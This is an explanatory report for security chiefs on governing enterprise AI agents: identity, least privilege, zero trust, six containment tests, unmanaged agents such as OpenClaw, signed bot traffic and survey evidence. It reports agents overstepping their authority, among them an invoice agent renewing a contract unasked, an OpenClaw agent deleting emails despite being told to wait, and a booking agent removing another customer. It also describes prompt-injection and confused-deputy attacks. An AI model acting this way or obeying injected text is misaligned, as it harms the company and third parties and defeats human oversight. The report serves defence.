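# AI agents in the enterprise: how CISOs manage their identities, monitor them and test their containment

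## What is an AI agent, and why is it a CISO's concern?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can look up a record, change it, email somebody about the change and then choose its next step. A person may see none of this until the work is over. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists possible uses in companies, from managing calendars to analysing security data and deploying software.

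The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security. Much of the job is knowing which people and programs can reach which systems, and companies handle people and programs differently. Employees use judgement and can ask when a request falls outside their role. Conventional programs run much faster and follow steps their developers set in advance. An AI agent runs at the speed of a program but, somewhat like an employee, works out what to do as it goes.

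### The parts of an agent

One example of an AI agent is the invoice agent in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders. The agent checks suppliers' invoices and pays the ones that are in order.

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can read an invoice but cannot pay it. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the place where it runs. Tools are the services the harness can call, which for the invoice agent are the purchase orders, the vendor records, a mailbox and the payment system. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists these three parts and a fourth, the environment, which is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. The same agent has access to different data on a corporate laptop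 inside the company network than on a personal phone. Security teams often use the term "runtime" for the running process and the laptop, server or container around it.

The last component on the list is memory, which *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* includes among an agent's components. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance in 2026 with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some memory lasts only for one task, while some persists, so what an agent read last month can affect what it does today.

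*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together in a loop. An agent that processes invoices would use the same loop. Suppose a finance clerk asks it to process a bill from a stationery supplier.

1. The harness assembles a prompt: the standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the clerk's request. It sends this text to the model.
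2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests the matching purchase order.
3. The harness makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model.
4. The model requests the vendor record, then perhaps an email in which the supplier explained a changed delivery charge. Each result joins the prompt.
5. Once the details agree, the model requests a payment and the harness submits it. The model then writes a closing message to the clerk, which ends the loop.

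Two features of this cycle matter for security. The model can act on the payment system only through other software, so a company can check each request before that software carries it out. But everything the agent reads is added to the same text as its instructions.

An agent's closing message is a poor record of what it did. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it has changed. For an invoice agent, the equivalent is the payments it has made. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls. When the accumulated text grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the later steps of a long task rely on a condensed account of the earlier ones.

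The harness does not by itself confine the agent. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex (a restricted area for running commands) covers the built-in tool for shell commands. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, must enforce their own limits.

### The subscription renewal

OpenAI uses the invoice agent to show how an agent can go wrong while passing every access check. While processing invoices, the agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Invoice work depends on the subscription, so the agent tries to renew it. The company may well permit payments to that vendor and of that size, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract, which has legal consequences.

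| Situation | Employee | Conventional software | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice comes in | Reads it and submits it for payment | Applies fixed matching rules and pays | Interprets it and pays through approved tools |
| The signing subscription is about to lapse | Sees a new commitment and refers it upwards | Stops, since no rule covers the case | May infer that renewal helps the task, and try to pay |
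| Where the limit lies | Approval policy for the person's role | The validation rules themselves | Authority for the task alone, with a separate approval for anything beyond it |

The comparison is an illustration from OpenAI, which sells agents and gives no figures on how often an agent would behave this way. It also presents the other two columns favorably. A hurried clerk may approve a renewal without checking it, and a badly written payment rule will renew a subscription every year without anyone reviewing it.

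Even if these objections hold, the methods that work for the clerk and the program don't settle in advance what the agent will do about a lapsing subscription. A manager can train the clerk and hold the clerk to account, and an auditor can read the program's rules before it runs. The company can write "refer new contracts to a manager" into the agent's instructions, but OpenAI itself regards instructions alone as a weak defence. It recommends an approval step outside the agent that applies regardless of the model's output.

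### Identity and access

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that requester may do. In the renewal case, authentication works because the payment system correctly identifies the agent. The authorisation is weak because it covers the vendor and the amount but not the purpose.

In security, a principal is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant rights to. A principal proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, a key or a digital token, which usually works only for a limited time and range of uses.

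The standard rule for deciding how many rights a principal should have is least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry defines it as limiting users, and the processes that act for them, to the minimum access that their assigned tasks require. *Least Privilege* (2025), a minimum standard from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), ties that minimum to "pre-approved functions", which are hard to specify for an agent. A company can list in advance what a payroll program does, but it cannot fully list what an invoice agent will need when a supplier sends a credit note in an odd format and the explanation is in somebody's inbox. Booth and colleagues treat this as an open question and ask the public how an organisation should set least privilege when it cannot fully predict an agent's actions at deployment.

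Giving an agent plenty of access is tempting because it avoids interruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of excessive access, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Programs have long had their own accounts, called service accounts, which let a job such as a nightly payment run work without an employee's login. These accounts often carry more rights than the program uses. The extra rights stay unused as long as the program follows a fixed script and no attacker takes it over. If a company runs an agent under the same account, the model might select actions that use any of those rights.

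These ideas are part of a broader design called zero trust. On older corporate networks, any user or intruder who got into the internal network could reach a wide range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's Special Publication 800-207, defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request, on the assumption that the network is already compromised. The organisation does not trust a requester for being inside the company network, and each grant of access covers only one resource for one session. The decision can depend on the state of the requesting device, the time, and whether the requester's behaviour differs from its usual pattern.

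In a zero trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues compare the arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed the one checkpoint is trusted throughout the departure area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource to shrink the trusted area behind it.

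The publication predates today's agents but fits them fairly well, since the requesters it covers include applications and other non-human entities. The renewal case shows its limits. The payment request would come from a known identity on a healthy server and go to a system the agent uses every day, so a zero trust policy would let it through unless somebody had written the task's boundaries into the rules. The framework allows such rules, but the company has to supply them.

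### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The renewal was an honest mistake. An attacker can also produce such an action deliberately.

In a prompt injection, an attacker makes an agent act against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in content it reads. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to replace the bank details on file. The attack is called indirect when, as here, the attacker has no direct access to the AI system and waits for it to read the text.

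In a confused deputy attack, someone with limited rights tricks a more privileged program into misusing its access. The attacker does not need to steal the program's credentials, because the program itself makes the request that the attacker is not allowed to make.

David C connects the two ideas in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can prevent it because databases treat commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and the clerk's request and the supplier's hidden sentence are both just text. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies,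 and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. In his view, filters and training can make attacks harder, but designers should assume that some will succeed and restrict what the system can then do.

Anthropic takes much the same position, even though it sells agents and would gain from being able to promise more. The company trains its models to recognise prompt injections, monitors live traffic for attacks and hires outside testers, but it says these measures together are no guarantee.

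The government agencies describe a hypothetical scenario similar to that of the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The attack works without any failure of authentication, and the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, which delays detection.

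### Why agents cut across a CISO's controls

A CISO normally controls how people and programs get and lose accounts, how they sign in, what software may connect to company systems, what the logs record and what happens after a breach. These controls work best when new software is reviewed before use and then keeps behaving as it did during the review.

A finance or sales team will also often set up an agent itself, sometimes on a single employee's computer. TechTarget's *How to fix cybersecurity's agentic AI identity crisis*, an article by the security consultant Matthew Smith, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, by default without a sandbox, and can operate the command line, files, email, calendar and browser. Researchers who scanned copies exposed to the internet found leaked keys and conversation histories in plain text.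 An agent is unmanaged if it works with company data outside the organisation's controls. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools, so banning unmanaged agents may not help.

These agents also hold credentials, because they could do little useful work without them. A chatbot's error produces wrong text that someone can notice, but the invoice agent's error can be a completed payment, and the company that deployed the agent is responsible for it.

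The agencies warn that agents can also act faster than people can monitor them. A person could approve each step, but Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task needs dozens of approvals. Its coding product now has a mode in which the user approves the whole plan at the start and can still interrupt the work. Users have fewer prompts to review, but the plan may not cover something the agent discovers later, such as a subscription, so oversight then depends largely on whether the agent stops to ask. Anthropic found that its model Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more. This is a company's finding about its own model, and it does not show that Claude paused when it mattered.

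Drawing on public comments on the concept paper, NIST concluded that many of the identity problems around agents are decades old. The Australian directorate and its partners likewise want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. OpenAI also regards the underlying concepts as familiar.

The agencies and OpenAI disagree about what agents should be used for. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. OpenAI treats an agent that pays invoices as an ordinary deployment that needs firm boundaries. On a plain reading of the agencies' advice, such an agent is not low-risk because it can send company money to outsiders, and a CISO who approves one is going beyond what five governments recommend. NIST has not yet finished a practice guide either. *Software and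 AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from NIST's NCCoE, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

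## What puts an agent inside or outside the security architecture?

A company's security architecture is its connected set of controls for identity, access, isolation, logging and response. On older corporate networks, those controls could normally reach a program on a company machine. But where an agent runs is a poor guide to whether the company can govern it.

Suppose an employee installs OpenClaw, the open-source agent that can operate its user's files, email and browser, on a company laptop. Installing it requires no administrator rights, and it produces no distinctive traffic for standard monitoring tools to flag, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*. The security team may not know that the agent exists, even though the laptop connects to the company's network.

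Now suppose the company rents the invoice agent as a service that runs entirely on a provider's servers. The company can still decide who may start the agent, which records it can read and which payments need a person's approval, and it can cut off the agent's access to the payment system. The company has more control over this agent than over the one on its own laptop.

### Six tests

Recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies overlap with OpenAI's in six places. Neither set includes a single test of whether an agent is under control, but together they can be combined into six questions to ask about any agent.

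1. Does an inventory list the agent and name its owner? OpenAI wants each entry to record the agent's business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The agencies add that a company should regularly compare its registry with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is missing from it.
2. Does the agent have its own identity? The agencies want each agent to hold its own keys or certificates. If an agent uses an employee's login, other systems cannot tell the two apart.
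3. Does each affected system enforce the limits on the agent's authority? The payment system should itself refuse a payment above the threshold, whatever the agent requests, and it should check every request. The agencies describe a hypothetical support agent that relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can then use account functions that should need a fresh check.
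4. Does anything outside the model confine the runtime? The machine or container should limit which files the agent can open, which programs it can run and which network addresses it can contact. In the same scenario, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because nothing separates them from the support agent.
5. Do logs record what the agent did and for whom? The agent should have no way to alter them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent does both, because it can write to the whole file system.
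6. Can the company stop the agent? OpenAI points out that this takes two separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service holding a valid token, and withdrawing a credential does not halt work already under way.

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for confirmation. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, which relies on her own posts. Because the off switch worked only at the machine itself, a security team in another building could not have used it. A July 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists ways to interrupt or halt an agent alongside live monitoring, alerts and logs.

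### What partial compliance means

Many agents will pass some of these tests and fail others. Adding up the passes is misleading because each test guards against a different failure. If a company logs an agent's actions but cannot stop the agent, the security team can only watch the damage. The hijacked procurement agent in the agencies' scenario had a valid identity, but this did not limit the damage.

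Failing one test can also invalidate a pass on another. When an agent borrows an employee's login, its actions appear in the logs as the employee's, and the company cannot revoke the agent's access without locking the employee out. Sam Curry, CISO of the security vendor Zscaler, told Techzine that organisations need to track which agents represent which people and what each agent may do.

The answers can differ between systems and change over time. An invoice agent may face strict limits in the payment system but none in the shared mailbox. OpenAI warns that an update may allow a read-only connector to write data, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

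How much a failed test matters depends on the harm the agent could do. OpenAI suggests looking at the most consequential effect an agent can complete before it needs another independent decision. Incomplete logs are a minor problem for an agent that summarises public reports, but a serious one for an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records and could disclose them by some other permitted route.

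A sensible rule is to treat an agent as managed only on the systems where it passes all six tests, and to keep it away from other important systems until it passes there too. Dividing the network into zones makes this rule easier to follow. Curry, whose company sells products for this purpose, suggests that a sales department could experiment with agents in its own zone while functions that need stability stay separate.

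An agent can pass all six tests and still make wrong decisions. If its payment limits are too loose, for example, the invoice agent could pass them all and still renew the document-signing subscription.

### Who controls what

Whether a company can run these tests itself depends on how it deploys the agent. OpenAI distinguishes deployments by who manages the agent, where its harness runs and which systems it can reach.

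In an enterprise-managed deployment, the company runs the agent on infrastructure it controls. It manages the runtime, the credentials and the access rules, so it is responsible for all six tests. The provider supplies only the model but still processes whatever text the harness sends. For an invoice agent, that text includes suppliers' emails and bank details.

In a platform-managed deployment, the provider also operates the harness. It must secure the service, keep customers' data separate and protect any credentials the platform stores. The company decides who or what may start the agent, which data and applications it may use, how much authority it has and when a person must approve an action. Confinement is the hardest test to check here because the company may be unable to inspect the runtime. OpenAI accepts that customers may be unable to see parts of the infrastructure and advises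 them to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

A local agent's harness runs on a laptop or server that the company controls, though the model is often remote. The agent may run shell commands, control the browser and open files on that machine, so the company has to confine it there. The text of those files may still go to the model provider. An approved coding agent and a hidden copy of OpenClaw can both run this way, and they differ in the controls the company has put around the machine.

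In a hybrid deployment, the harness might run at the provider and reach the company's data through a connector inside the company's network. OpenAI stresses that the company remains responsible for the connector even when a remote agent starts the request. One task can therefore leave records in both organisations, and an investigator may need both sets to reconstruct it.

OpenAI is a provider, so it has an interest in where these lines fall. Under its scheme, whoever deploys the agent always remains responsible for the outcome. The government agencies, which have no product to sell, also tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. Neither document specifies what a particular contract requires of a provider, so a CISO has to check that separately.

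### Employees' unapproved agents

Some agents reach company systems without any such arrangement. Employees bring in some of them, and others belong to customers, suppliers or strangers. A company can ban an employee's agent or bring it under control, but it has little say over how a stranger's agent is built or run.

OpenClaw is the best-known example of an agent that employees bring in. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first released it as Clawdbot. Users send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and can add skills, which are folders of written instructions and scripts. According to TechTarget, the security firm Bitsight counted 679 copies exposed to the public internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February. These figures don't show how many of the copies were on company machines.

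A copy of OpenClaw that an employee installs on their own initiative will usually fail all six tests. Nobody has listed it, it uses the employee's own email tokens and keys, and it runs without a sandbox by default. Its skills add further risk from outside. In early 2026, researchers found malicious code in roughly 17 per cent of the skills in OpenClaw's public registry, according to TechTarget.

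IMDA, a Singapore government agency, says in a case study that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users must be ready to add guardrails themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, the project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, said that no perfectly secure set-up exists and that he would not give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business.

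Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) gives the strictest advice. It classes OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and unsuitable for a standard workstation. It advises companies evaluating OpenClaw to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with credentials created for the purpose and no sensitive data. It also tells them to monitor the agent continuously and plan to rebuild the machine. *OpenClaw*, a guide by the security vendor Malwarebytes, relays further conditions from Microsoft, including short-lived tokens and a block on all outbound connections except approved ones. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells security products and its own agents. O'Reilly has the opposite interest but is just as cautious about access.

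Together these conditions would bring OpenClaw much closer to passing the tests. The web-proxy company Massive took a similar approach, according to an Ars Technica report reposted on SoylentNews. On 26 January its chief executive, Jason Grad, told his 20 employees to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts. The company later tested the agent on isolated cloud machines and released a product for OpenClaw users, but it still barred the agent from its own systems unless protections were in place.

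Advisers disagree about whether companies should try to ban OpenClaw. According to Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, most organisations with reasonably mature controls should be able to block it. The chief executive of a large software company told Ars Technica anonymously that the company's devices allow only about 15 programs and should block everything else automatically. An allowlist like this would stop OpenClaw even though users can install it without administrator rights. TechTarget argues against an outright ban because employees may adopt such agents anyway. It recommends managing each copy like a privileged service account, with formal approval, regular reviews and a removal procedure.

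Blocking programs on company devices does not stop an employee from connecting a work account to an agent that runs at home or is hosted by a start-up. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a brief summary of an article in The Hacker News, lists several ways to do this, including a consent screen in a cloud service, passwords saved in a browser that the agent manages, and personal access keys. The summary is a weak source, but these are ordinary features of cloud accounts. A company that wants to keep out unapproved agents therefore has to restrict which connections its accounts accept as well as which programs its laptops run.

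### Agents that belong to outsiders

ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a user's AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system. The agent reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

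The directorate treats the case as an example of an agent finding an unintended shortcut to its goal. The case also shows a weakness in the gym's booking system, which apparently accepted changes that the gym's rules forbade. Although the gym could not have inventoried, confined or switched off this agent, it could have made the system reject early bookings and prevent one customer from altering another's place, whether the request came from a person, a script or an agent.

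A company's relationship with an agent's owner determines what else the company can demand. It can contractually require a supplier to register its agent and use a separate account with narrow rights. A customer's login identifies the customer but may not reveal whether a person or an agent is using it. With a stranger's agent, the company may have no information beyond the request itself.

Websites have long identified automated visitors by their network address and by the User-Agent, a label that the visiting program sends about itself. Anyone can fake the label, and on cloud platforms many unrelated customers rent addresses from the same owner. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a cryptographic alternative. Their draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.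 It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can recognise the operator's address from one visit to the next, and log, limit, allow or block its requests.

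Suppose an online shop receives a signed order from a shopping agent. The signature shows that the signer holds a key published at a given address, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the customer authorised the purchase. Meunier and Major leave authorisation and delegation out of the protocol, so the shop still needs its own login and perhaps a confirmation from the customer.

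The signature has technical limits too. Someone who captures a signed request can send it again until the signature expires. If the signature covers only the name of the site, the attacker can also use it for a different page or action on that site. The draft has no way to revoke a key. An operator can remove a stolen key from its published list, but sites may keep accepting the key until they refresh their stored copies of the list. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address, because the protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

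Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn against drawing conclusions from that, since an unsigned request may come from a person, a harmless program or an attacker. They also advise sites to distinguish an invalid signature from one the site could not check, for example because the operator's key server was down.

The site's operator still decides whether to refuse a request. A shop might let any visitor read its catalogue, slow down heavy unsigned traffic and require a customer login for purchases. ClawBeat reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse assistant because it did not identify itself as a bot.

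It is unclear how widely companies use signed requests. *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, reports that OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud service and Vercel can check signatures. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, so two of those companies are also behind the proposal. The post gives April 2026 as the deadline for sending the specifications to the IETF's steering group, but the September version was still a working-group draft.

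There is less official guidance on external agents. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of NIST's first project, which focuses on enterprise uses where organisations have more control and visibility. They suggest later stages could cover public-facing agents.

### Five agents compared

The table applies the six tests to a typical version of five agents. A particular company's arrangements could change any of the answers.

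| Agent | Inventory and owner | Own identity | Limits enforced by the system it uses | Confined runtime | Logs | Stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent that the company set up with full controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inside |
| Assistant built into a vendor's sales software | Yes, if the company lists it | Depends on the vendor | Yes, through the software's permissions | Vendor's responsibility | Whatever the vendor supplies | Company can switch off the feature | Inside if the vendor's evidence is adequate |
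| Developer's approved local coding agent | Yes | Often the developer's login | Yes, through repository rules | Only with a sandbox | Partial | On the laptop, and by revoking access | Partly inside |
| Employee's personal agent | No | No, uses the employee's login | Only the employee's normal limits | No | Appears as the employee | Only by cutting off the employee's account | Outside |
| Customer's shopping agent | No | At most a signed request | Yes, through the shop's own rules | No | Shop's side only | Shop can only refuse its requests | Outside, but subject to the shop's limits |

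A vendor's assistant is easy to overlook because it arrives inside software the company has already approved. That approval did not cover the actions the assistant can now take, so the company should add the assistant to its inventory and review it again when its abilities change.

The coding agent is the least clear-cut of the five. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks the agent to fix a bug, but the code contains hidden instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The agent may follow those instructions on the developer's laptop. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent is not allowed to merge its own work, so the harm does not reach the finished product. But those rules do not protect the other files and passwords on the laptop. To bring the agent fully inside the security architecture, the company would also need to run it in a sandbox,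 give it its own credentials and keep complete logs of its activity.

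## How many agents run outside it, and how are they found?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the agents that run outside companies' security controls. The available evidence comes from surveys, mostly funded by security vendors, and from the same industry's usage data. It suggests that companies often discover agents they did not know about. A CISO will learn more from searching the company's own systems than from this evidence.

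### The main surveys

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) is based on answers from 306 CISOs and other security executives in six countries. Okta sells identity software. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed IT and security professionals about agents they had discovered. Token Security, which sells agent security products, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Zenity, another vendor, did the same for the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* (February 2026) combines data from Microsoft products with a survey of data security leaders.

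| Source | Sample | What it asked or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | 306 security executives, June 2026 | Confidence that they can identify all their agents | 47% |
| Okta | Same | Any unsanctioned use of AI, including agents | 68% see at least some |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Discovery of a previously unknown agent in the past year | 82%, half of them more than once |
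| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Number of unsanctioned agents | 54% report between 1 and 100 |
| Microsoft | Activity in two Microsoft products, November 2025 | Fortune 500 companies with active agents | More than 80% |
| Microsoft | 1,725 data security leaders, July and August 2025 | Organisations implementing specific controls for generative AI | 47% |
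| Microsoft | Same | Employees' use of unapproved agents | 29% |

Microsoft's three figures are all narrower than their headlines suggest. The 80 per cent covers only agents that customers built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, two Microsoft tools that need little or no programming. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), the blog post announcing the report, counts an agent as active if it is in production and either one user engaged with it or it ran once on its own in the past 28 days. A company could qualify with a single agent that answered one question. The figure also does not separate approved agents from unapproved ones.

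The 47 per cent figure comes from Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), for which the research firm Hypothesis Group surveyed security leaders in ten countries at organisations with at least 500 employees. The leaders' priorities included keeping sensitive data out of AI tools and training staff to use those tools safely. A company can do both without having any control over what its agents do.

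The 29 per cent figure is the hardest to interpret. Microsoft claimed in a press release headline that nearly one in three employees use unapproved agents, and attributes the figure to the Hypothesis Group survey. But that survey questioned security leaders, not employees, and the full survey report does not include the figure. It could be the leaders' estimate of what their staff do, or the share of leaders who had seen any such use. Without the wording of the question, a CISO should not treat it as a measured share of the workforce. The survey also predates OpenClaw.

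### Why the figures do not add up to one estimate

The sources count different things. Okta's 68 per cent includes unsanctioned AI of any kind, even an employee's private chatbot account. The 82 per cent in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) covers any unknown "agent or workflow", and some automated workflows would not meet a stricter definition of an agent.

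Respondents also cannot count agents they have not found. In the Token Security survey, 68 per cent claimed high visibility into their agents. If that figure and the 82 per cent who had found an unknown agent both cover the whole sample, at least half the respondents belong to both groups. The Alliance calls this misplaced confidence, which is a fair reading, though a company that searches carefully will also find more unknown agents than one that never looks. A company that reports none may be well run or may not have searched. In Okta's survey, German respondents were the most confident about overseeing their agents, yet 58 per cent of them placed their organisation in the two lowest of four maturity levels.

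Some of the samples are small too. Okta reports that 74 per cent of US respondents struggle with a lack of visibility, but only about 43 of its respondents were in the United States.

Most of the sponsors sell products to address the problem they measure. Okta and Microsoft each promote a product for managing agents in the same report as their figures. This influences which questions the sponsors ask and which results they headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. The Alliance's two surveys, conducted only months apart, also gave different rates for security incidents involving agents, with 47 per cent in the Zenity survey and 65 per cent in the Token Security one.

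### Usage data and official statistics

Usage data doesn't rely on respondents' guesses, but it covers only a vendor's customers. In June 2026, Snyk, which sells tools for securing code, scanned about 1.39 million repositories belonging to 3,044 enterprise accounts. According to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026), 33 per cent of the accounts had an agent framework, an MCP server or both. An agent framework is a code library for building agents, and an MCP server offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Either can be in a repository without anyone running an agent.

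The clearest evidence is on coding agents. Netskope (2026), which inspects companies' network traffic, found Claude Code in use at 75 per cent of the organisations it studied and Codex at 58 per cent, up from less than 1 per cent for each a year earlier. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) found from data on employees' devices that 55.5 per cent of developers used an AI coding assistant in June, down from a peak of 60.5 per cent in May. Neither set of figures shows how many of these tools the companies had approved.

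Official statistics don't come from companies with a product to sell, but they cover AI in general rather than agents specifically. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was about 37 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. In Britain, 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees use AI, according to official data reported in UKTN's *UK businesses ‘use AI to support staff, not replace them’* (2026).

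These figures are hard to reconcile with an earlier claim by Okta that 91 per cent of organisations were already using agents in 2025, because agents are only one kind of AI and fewer companies should be using them than use AI at all. Much of the gap probably comes from who answers the surveys. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, notes that estimates vary substantially with the method, and that surveys of senior executives put AI use at 71 per cent of UK firms and 78 per cent of US firms. The official figures may also be too low, since the person filling in the form may not know what colleagues have installed.

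### Six places to look

No single record lists every agent, so a search has to combine several. A sensible place to start is the list of outside applications that employees have connected to their work accounts. When an employee connects one, the account's provider usually shows a consent screen and records the access granted. Most of these connections use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without its password. Okta's examples are the code editor Cursor connected to GitHub, Claude connected to Google Workspace, and meeting notetakers connected to calendars. An administrator can export the list, begin with the applications that can change data, and ask the employee who connected each one what it does. The list misses agents that use a saved password, a personal access key or an open browser session. It can also miss an assistant that a vendor adds to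 software the company already uses, because the assistant may not need a new grant of access.

Security teams can also look for agents on laptops and servers. Device-management software can list programs, browser extensions and running processes, and a search for known configuration folders can find local agents such as OpenClaw. The search terms need frequent updating because the tools employees use change quickly. Cyberhaven found that the number of Claude Desktop users grew by 1,233 per cent between January and June 2026, from a small base, while use of Microsoft's Copilot desktop application fell by 82 per cent. Device records miss agents on personal computers and agents that run on a provider's servers. Okta adds that a local agent looks like any other permitted process in the employee's session.

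Outbound traffic shows which machines contact model providers. A server that calls a model every few minutes through the night is more likely to be running an agent than a laptop whose owner opens a chatbot twice a day. Traffic records miss models that run locally, and Netskope found that 41 per cent of organisations use Ollama, a program for running them. The records also miss agents in a provider's cloud that connect directly to the company's other cloud services. Netskope's count of MCP traffic covers only servers on the public internet, so it leaves out tools on the agent's machine or inside the company network.

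A company's own teams build agents in its cloud and code-platform accounts. In the Token Security survey, 51 per cent of respondents said that unexpected agents emerged in internal automation or scripting environments, and 47 per cent named platforms for building on language models. The security team can search repositories for agent frameworks, list the cloud accounts that hold keys for model providers, and export a list of the agents registered in tools such as Copilot Studio. A repository scan cannot show whether the code is running, and it misses agents that employees build in accounts the company does not administer.

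Finance staff can find AI subscriptions that bypassed the purchasing process by searching card statements and expense claims for AI vendors, then ask each buyer what the tool connects to. This method misses free tools and those employees pay for themselves. In Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the browser-security firm LayerX, 47 per cent of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under a corporate email address, 14.4 per cent ran on personal plans. Expense data can also miss bundled products. Cyberhaven notes that Codex comes with ChatGPT plans at little or no extra cost, so a ChatGPT invoice does not show whether anyone uses the coding agent.

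Finally, the company can ask its staff. Only people can explain what an agent is for and who would notice if it stopped. But they forget, they may not think of a workflow as an agent, and they have reason to keep quiet if they expect a ban. Even compulsory declarations can be incomplete, as the US government's inventory of its own AI shows. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the inventory listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025. In an earlier audit, the GAO, Congress's auditor, told 15 agencies to add missing information to their inventories. The White House budget office knowingly accepts one gap because, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), it is impracticable to report every instance of AI in off-the-shelf products individually.

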